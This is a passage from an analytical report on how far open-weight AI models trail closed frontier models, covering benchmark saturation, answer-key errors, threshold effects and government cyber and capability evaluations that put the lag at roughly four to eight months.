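In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 60 text benchmarks. They divided the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by its standard error to get R, and used exp(−R²) as an index of saturation. An index near 1 means that the top models are indistinguishable. If the two invented models ranked first and fifth, the index would be 0.81 on the easier test and 0.003 on the harder one.

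Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. That count is rough because Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to keep a few very large tests from dominating. A test of 198 questions therefore counts as having 14. With the true number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category out of the study's five, and fewer would probably count as saturated. The order of the benchmarks barely changes, though.

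Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, as expected from their smaller standard errors. Keeping a benchmark private protects it against leaks but doesn't make its questions harder. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, though the study included only four of them.

### Wrong answer keys

If a benchmark's answer key contains errors, even a perfect model scores less than 100%. The best models then cluster around, say, 90%, and the last 10 points look like room for improvement when there is none. The faulty tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified had this effect.

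FrontierMath had a bigger problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
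| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

If a perfect model had lost a point on each of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, it would have scored 62%. The maximum score may have been higher, since some errors might not have affected the answer. A maximum of 62% on the harder invented test would cut the leader's 38-point advantage to 24 points, because the leader would lose more correct answers than the follower.

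According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcements, correcting the benchmark raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. The errors therefore matter more for lag studies that use fixed thresholds than for deciding which model is ahead. A score of 50% was harder to reach on the old version than on the new one, so a study that mixes the two would compare a leader and a follower that took different tests.

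### Crowded tests and harder ones

CAISI ran all the models itself, so differences in how companies test their own models don't affect these scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, another closed model, is a useful third case.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition maths) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (competition maths) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
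| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

Judging by the first three rows, DeepSeek V4 Pro had caught up with Claude Opus 4.6, but it was 16 or 17 points behind in the last two.

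GPQA Diamond is nearly saturated, but it can still separate GPT-5.5 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The six-point gap between them is about 12 questions, or 2.4 standard errors. On SMT, GPT-5.5's 3-point lead is almost as large in log-odds as its 33-point lead on ARC-AGI-2 (1.4 compared with 1.5). But a maths competition has only a few dozen problems, so one or two answers could account for the whole SMT lead.

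An unsaturated benchmark doesn't always show a wide gap. Scores on FrontierScience are well below the maximum, yet GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by only 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores lower than DeepSeek. ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench are also the two tests whose questions CAISI describes as held out, so contamination of the public tests could partly explain why the gap is wider on these two. Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation, because CAISI also found a wide gap (71% compared with 32%) on hard cyber challenges that it doesn't list as held out.

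Newer models show a similar contrast. On the 51 hardest tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra both solved around 90% and were one task apart. On *DAYJOB*, a test of AI agents on tax work from the data company Surge AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 22.9% and Kimi K3 13.4%. But the result depends on the choice of follower. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 21.4%, almost level with GPT-6 Astra but well below the test's leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 38.3%.

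A test can also be too hard to separate models well, because scores rise as slowly with ability near the bottom of the scale as they do near the top. Artificial Analysis reported in April 2026 that the three best open-weight models scored between 4% and 12% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5. Small differences among the three are weak evidence of which is the most able.

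### Easy and hard thresholds

The choice of threshold can change an estimated catch-up rate enormously. The clearest evidence is from image recognition. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential 2012 model, as their threshold and found that the compute needed to reach it had halved every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed how much estimated halving times depend on the threshold. The table's last column converts the paper's halving times into yearly rates.

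| Accuracy on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs | Halving time, months | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.5 | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | 250,000-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as about a tenfold difference, which is right for the halving times. The corresponding yearly rates differ by a factor of more than 80,000.

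Better methods look unimportant if the threshold is easy, because early models can soon reach it with more compute. They get almost all the credit if the threshold is hard, because the old methods might need an astronomical amount of compute to reach it, or might never reach it.

Another invented example shows how this happens. An old method gets at least 10% of questions wrong however much compute it uses, and a new one gets at least 5% wrong. With one unit of compute, each method's error rate is 40 percentage points above its minimum, and this excess halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

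| Threshold | Old method needs | New method needs | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% correct | 10 units | 4.8 units | 2.1 |
| 85% correct | 1,000 units | 100 units | 10 |
| 89% correct | 210,000 units | 550 units | 385 |
| 90% correct | Impossible | 1,000 units | Infinite |

The same improvement in method therefore saves half the compute at one threshold and over 99% at another. No single number describes the saving.

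Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing an arbitrary threshold by fitting one curve to over a hundred models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every nine months, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

The pattern is less regular for language models. MIRI's fastest rate was at a fairly high score level, but Ho and colleagues found the slowest rates in their two highest bands of ability. Mertens and colleagues found very large falls using an easy threshold, a normalised MMLU-Pro score of 15%, so those falls can't be due to a hard threshold. For policy, the best threshold is the level at which an ability starts to matter, even if there is more data for an easier one.

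Thresholds spaced evenly by score aren't spaced evenly by ability either. On the invented curve with a slope of 0.25, going from 50% to 55% takes 0.8 ability points, but going from 90% to 95% takes 3.0. An average that weights these thresholds equally therefore gives little weight to the highest scores, where each gain takes more ability.

### Gaps that no follower has closed

An average of completed lags is too low because it leaves out the gaps that are still open.

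Suppose a leader crosses two new thresholds at the start of every month for a year. Followers always match one of each pair after four months and the other after twelve, so the true average lag is eight months. At the end of the year, followers have closed nine of the quick gaps and one of the slow ones. The average lag for those ten is 4.8 months. Of the 14 gaps still open, 11 are slow.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and their methods work here too. Eighteen of the thresholds are at least four months old, and followers matched half of those at four months. The only slow gap old enough to have closed took twelve months. Counting half the thresholds at four months and half at twelve gives the correct average of eight months. But the twelve-month figure comes from a single gap, and the estimate holds only if recent thresholds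 behave like older ones.

Saturation makes the problem worse when a study combines several tests. A nearly saturated test contributes many completed lags because followers have closed almost every gap, while a hard test, where the leader is well ahead, contributes few. The average lag therefore mostly reflects tests on which catching up was easy. Ihle and colleagues dated each lag to the follower's release, a method that can't show how long today's open gaps will last.

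Even before any open-weight model matches a frontier model, the time since the frontier model's release is the minimum forward-looking lag. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the ECI in September 2026. No open-weight model had reached that score by the start of that month, so the lag was already more than four months.

Kimi K3's backward-looking lag was about five months in July. By extending the trend line for Chinese models, scaling01 forecast a forward-looking lag of 11 months behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Using the trends of the companies Moonshot and Z.ai instead gave just under nine months. These forecasts are fragile because scaling01 had to estimate Mythos Preview's ECI and used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI's September score for Kimi K3 was almost 2 points higher, which would shorten the forecasts if nothing else changed.

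### What an index repairs

An index such as the ECI can keep measuring progress after individual tests saturate, as long as it includes harder ones. In the first invented example, raising the leader's ability from 158 to 180 changes its expected score on the easier test by only 0.3 percentage points, so the estimate of the leader's ability depends mostly on the harder test.

If models saturate the hardest tests too, the index has the same problem as a single test. If a model got 100% on everything, its scores would put no upper limit on its estimated ability. The fitting method that Ho and colleagues describe includes a small penalty on extreme values, which would keep the estimate finite, but the estimate would then depend more on the penalty than on the model. Epoch AI also requires a minimum number of mid-range scores, so a model that scored above that range on all but three tests would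 get no ECI.

The uncertainty may already be growing for the most capable models. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1, from December 2024, is 2.8 points wide. In May 2026 the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro was 11 points wide and extended about twice as far above the estimate as below it. A ceiling on benchmark scores would produce that shape, although a new model with few test results would also have a wide interval.

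Errors in the answer keys distort the index because the formula assumes that a perfect model scores 100%. If errors cap scores at 95% on a test with a slope of 0.25, a perfect model would appear to be only 12 points above the test's difficulty. As a result, followers appear closer to the leader on the index than they are.

Adding new, very hard tests can cause the opposite error. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because most models still score near the bottom on them. A leading model with a moderate score on such a test would then seem further ahead than it is, until more models had done well.

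An index also can't show which abilities matter. As models approach the maximum score on older tests, the ranking of the best models depends increasingly on the skills covered by the few tests where scores can still rise. By scaling01's estimate, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index in July. But on FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

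## Lags found by outside evaluators on cyber and other held-out tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, are government institutes that test AI models themselves instead of relying on developers' scores. Their tests and Epoch AI's put the leading open-weight models of 2026 about four to eight months behind closed ones, with many of the figures close to six or seven months.

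Not every outside test uses held-out (private) questions. Of the nine main benchmarks in CAISI's July report, only PortBench is described as non-public.

### Cyber tasks, short and long

The tests in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) include 70 short security tasks. Of these, 18 suit a technically trained novice, 25 someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

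UK AISI matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the time between their releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the gap as 4.3 months in *Import AI 465* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

The lag was longer on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model when it came out. UK AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro's worst result.

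UK AISI gives less weight to the network tests because it has only a few of them. A model may also stall because it lacks cyber skill or because it can't sustain a long plan, and the step count can't distinguish the two. The range of 4 to 7 months is the spread between tests, not a statistical interval, and UK AISI warns against generalizing from it to other abilities.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), using different tests, also puts the model's cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6, but the match is only approximate. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 security puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, while Opus 4.6 had solved 46% in CAISI's May evaluation. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance, but under a strict rule requiring at least an equal score, GLM-5.2 would not have caught up on this test.

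UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July but did not report a lag in months. ExploitBench asks models to turn 41 known browser flaws into working exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. For the 32-step network test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3's overall cyber score has an unusually wide uncertainty interval because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

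*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index of cyber ability.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's more alarming account in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, arguing that models with the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have arrived five months after Anthropic announced it. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and a model can have the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview without being as good. CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 by 17 September, so if Epoch AI's lag runs from the model's release, GLM-5.3 is at the level closed models had reached by March at the latest, before Mythos Preview came out in April.

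### Whether the cyber lag is shrinking

UK AISI's estimates suggest that the lag has shortened, from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 to 4 to 7 months in 2026, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two models. UK AISI's Andrew Strait said in early June, before GLM-5.2 came out, that open-weight models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

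As with the lag on the ECI, faster progress at the frontier may explain part of the drop. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. At that pace, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that the leader can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the follower can. Its estimate of February 2026 was 4.7 months, and at that pace a lag of 4 to 7 months corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. (The newer estimate covers the period since late 2024, so the frontier may have been moving this fast for much of 2025 too.)

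Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and UK AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make a similar jump.

### Science, software and reasoning

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives the longest lag of 2026, about eight months. It covers cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The lag comes from a statistical model fitted to 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks. This statistical model works like the ECI, except that each individual task has its own difficulty and all tasks have the same slope.

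CAISI gives the five subjects equal weight and rescales the abilities so that a model scoring 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. Among leading US models, GPT-5 scored closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it came out about eight months earlier.

The 95% interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro's score is plus or minus 28 points. The US frontier gained roughly 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month, so 28 points equals about half a month of progress. The interval covers statistical error but not the choice of tests, which matters much more.

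Two months later, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That made the lag six months, but part of the change since the earlier evaluation could come from the tests. The July report's 15 benchmarks, which cover four subjects, don't include ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro was far behind GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also have very similar scores, although CAISI matched them with closed models released four months apart. On the eight benchmarks for which CAISI lists both, GLM-5.2 is more than three points ahead only on CTF-Archive, and it is two points behind on the unpublished PortBench.

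An older evaluation shows how much the lag can depend on the subject. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 but did not state a lag. The model scored 93% on SMT 2025, a maths competition, slightly above GPT-5, which was then three months old. But on the two cyber tests and SWE-bench Verified, it scored below Claude Opus 4, which was over five months old.

Epoch AI researchers Aden Ament and Greg Burnham tested visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs from three builds of IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes an earlier, informal version in which staff laid out and labelled the pieces, then asked AI models to find the step in the manual that first used each one.

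### Task length as a measure

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?*, the November 2025 Kimi K2 was level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this measure, with a horizon of 58 minutes, or 15 minutes if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. As of May 2026, this was METR's last measurement of a Chinese model, and it used an older method, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

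A study of cyber tasks used the same approach. It combined seven existing benchmarks with 291 new tasks. Ten security professionals helped estimate how long people would need for the new tasks. The best closed models had a horizon of 3.2 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5 lagged by 5.7 months, according to *Import AI 452*, an earlier issue of Clark's newsletter.

Small errors in a horizon can change the estimated lag by months. If the frontier's horizon doubles every 4.7 months and the follower's is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way, the lag is uncertain by 4.7 × log₂ 1.5, or about 2.7 months, in each direction.

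### Few tasks and few models

Matching an open-weight model to its nearest closed equivalent can only give a lag equal to the time between the two models' releases. If the candidates for GLM-5.2 are Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the possible lags are 4.3, 6.7 and 10.3 months. A small difference in score can therefore change the estimated lag by more than two months.

This may explain part of the disagreement about DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI calls it comparable to Opus 4.5, which implies a lag of five months. Clark places it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the same tasks. If he is right, GPT-5 is the strongest closed model it fully matches, and the lag is eight and a half months, close to CAISI's figure for all subjects.

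Small task sets make such a shift more likely. For a model that solves half of 70 tasks, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, even if repeated attempts average out all the randomness within each task. UK AISI's expert level has eight tasks, so a single task changes the score by 12.5 points. On the furniture test, 60 independent questions would give a standard error of about 9 points for the difference between two models with scores near 50%. The best score rose by about 5 points a month, so a 95% interval for the lag would extend more than three months either way. Photographs from the same build are probably related, which would widen the interval, but giving both models the same photographs would tend to narrow it.

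Long tests are expensive to repeat, so estimates of success rates can be imprecise. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Release dates add a smaller error. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters because of the cyber risk. A model is closed until its parameters are published, so counting from the launch makes the lag a little too short.

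### How token and money limits change the lag

An evaluator has to stop a model at some point, and the rule for stopping can favour one side.

| Test | Limit for each attempt |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 2.5 million tokens |
| UK AISI, network attacks | 100 million tokens |
| CAISI, PortBench and CTF-Archive | 1 million weighted tokens |
| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | 500,000 weighted tokens |
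| CAISI, ExploitBench | 300 messages |

CAISI's weighted count is

output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input includes text that the model reads again at every turn. A model that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct tokens, rereading them until its total input reaches 20 million, uses 692,000 weighted tokens, more than half of them from rereading. A message limit instead favours models that get more done in each message.

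A tight token limit can hide a leading model's advantage. In the network test, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where GLM-5.2 stalled. If an evaluator had stopped both models at that point, the measured lag would have been about four months. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 pulled ahead, and GLM-5.2's closest match was Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months.

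The token limit can also make the lag look longer than it is, if the open-weight model needs more tokens for each step and runs out while still making progress. This may have lowered Kimi K3's average of 17 steps. UK AISI checked for this effect on its short tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks, and the matching closed models stayed the same. The four-to-five-month lag on short tasks therefore doesn't seem to depend on the limit.

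Open-weight models would often do better with a fixed amount of money. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of one Opus run would buy 71 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model with an independent 2% chance of success in each run would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 runs, but extra runs don't help if the model always stalls at the same step.

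Most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's price advantage over Opus 4.5 disappears against GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model with a similar overall score. CAISI found that V4 Pro was anywhere from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

### Whether CAISI's comparisons are fair

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, compares Chinese models with American ones. It announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, under a headline about ["shortcomings and risks"]. The announcement covered performance, cost, security, censorship and possible risks to US national security. CAISI's place in the US government and the headline it chose are reasons to look closely at how it selects its tests.

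The weight given to each subject is open to question. Abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall score, and the only test CAISI listed for it was ARC-AGI-2, one of the model's weakest. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't select them by their results. This rules out the possibility that it dropped tests on which DeepSeek did well, but a different set of subjects, chosen just as honestly, could have given a shorter lag.

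CAISI also tested some leading closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the public can't use the versions it measured. This is reasonable for measuring ability, since a refusal would otherwise look like a failure. The Chinese models kept the refusals their developers had trained into them, which could have lowered their scores, but GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

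Other choices helped the Chinese models. CAISI ran them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and it reproduced the developers' published GPQA Diamond scores to rule out hosting errors. For GLM-5.2's maths tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai; scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also concluded that GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on cyber tasks, which is not a favourable result for US companies, and UK AISI found the same lag on its short tasks.

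The developers' own comparisons have the opposite bias, toward shorter lags. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, against 60% for the older Opus 4.6. But CAISI uses the same simple agent software for every model, which may understate what a developer can get out of its own model. UK AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open-weight models because it didn't tune its set-up for them.

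### Comparison with the index and with training compute

The lags found by outside evaluators are closer to the six months Epoch AI's May study gives under its strict rule than to its headline figure of four. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's eight months is almost the same as the 8.5 months on the ECI under the strict rule. For GLM-5.2, the outside figures range from four to seven months, while the ECI gives 6.9 or 8.3 depending on the starting date. Outside testing therefore doesn't always find a longer lag, although Ihle and colleagues found 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks. Most of the outside cyber results are for a skill on which Z.ai's models are strong, and CAISI's broader figures rely heavily on public tests.

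None of these studies gives a compute ratio, but a rough one can be calculated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and GPT-5's at 6.6 × 10^25, a ratio of 6.8. If the two models are equally capable, as CAISI found, that ratio over eight and a half months implies a catch-up rate of about 15-fold a year. But Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate "Speculative" and its DeepSeek V4 Pro estimate "Likely", and with that much uncertainty the ratio could be anywhere from 0.1 to 420.
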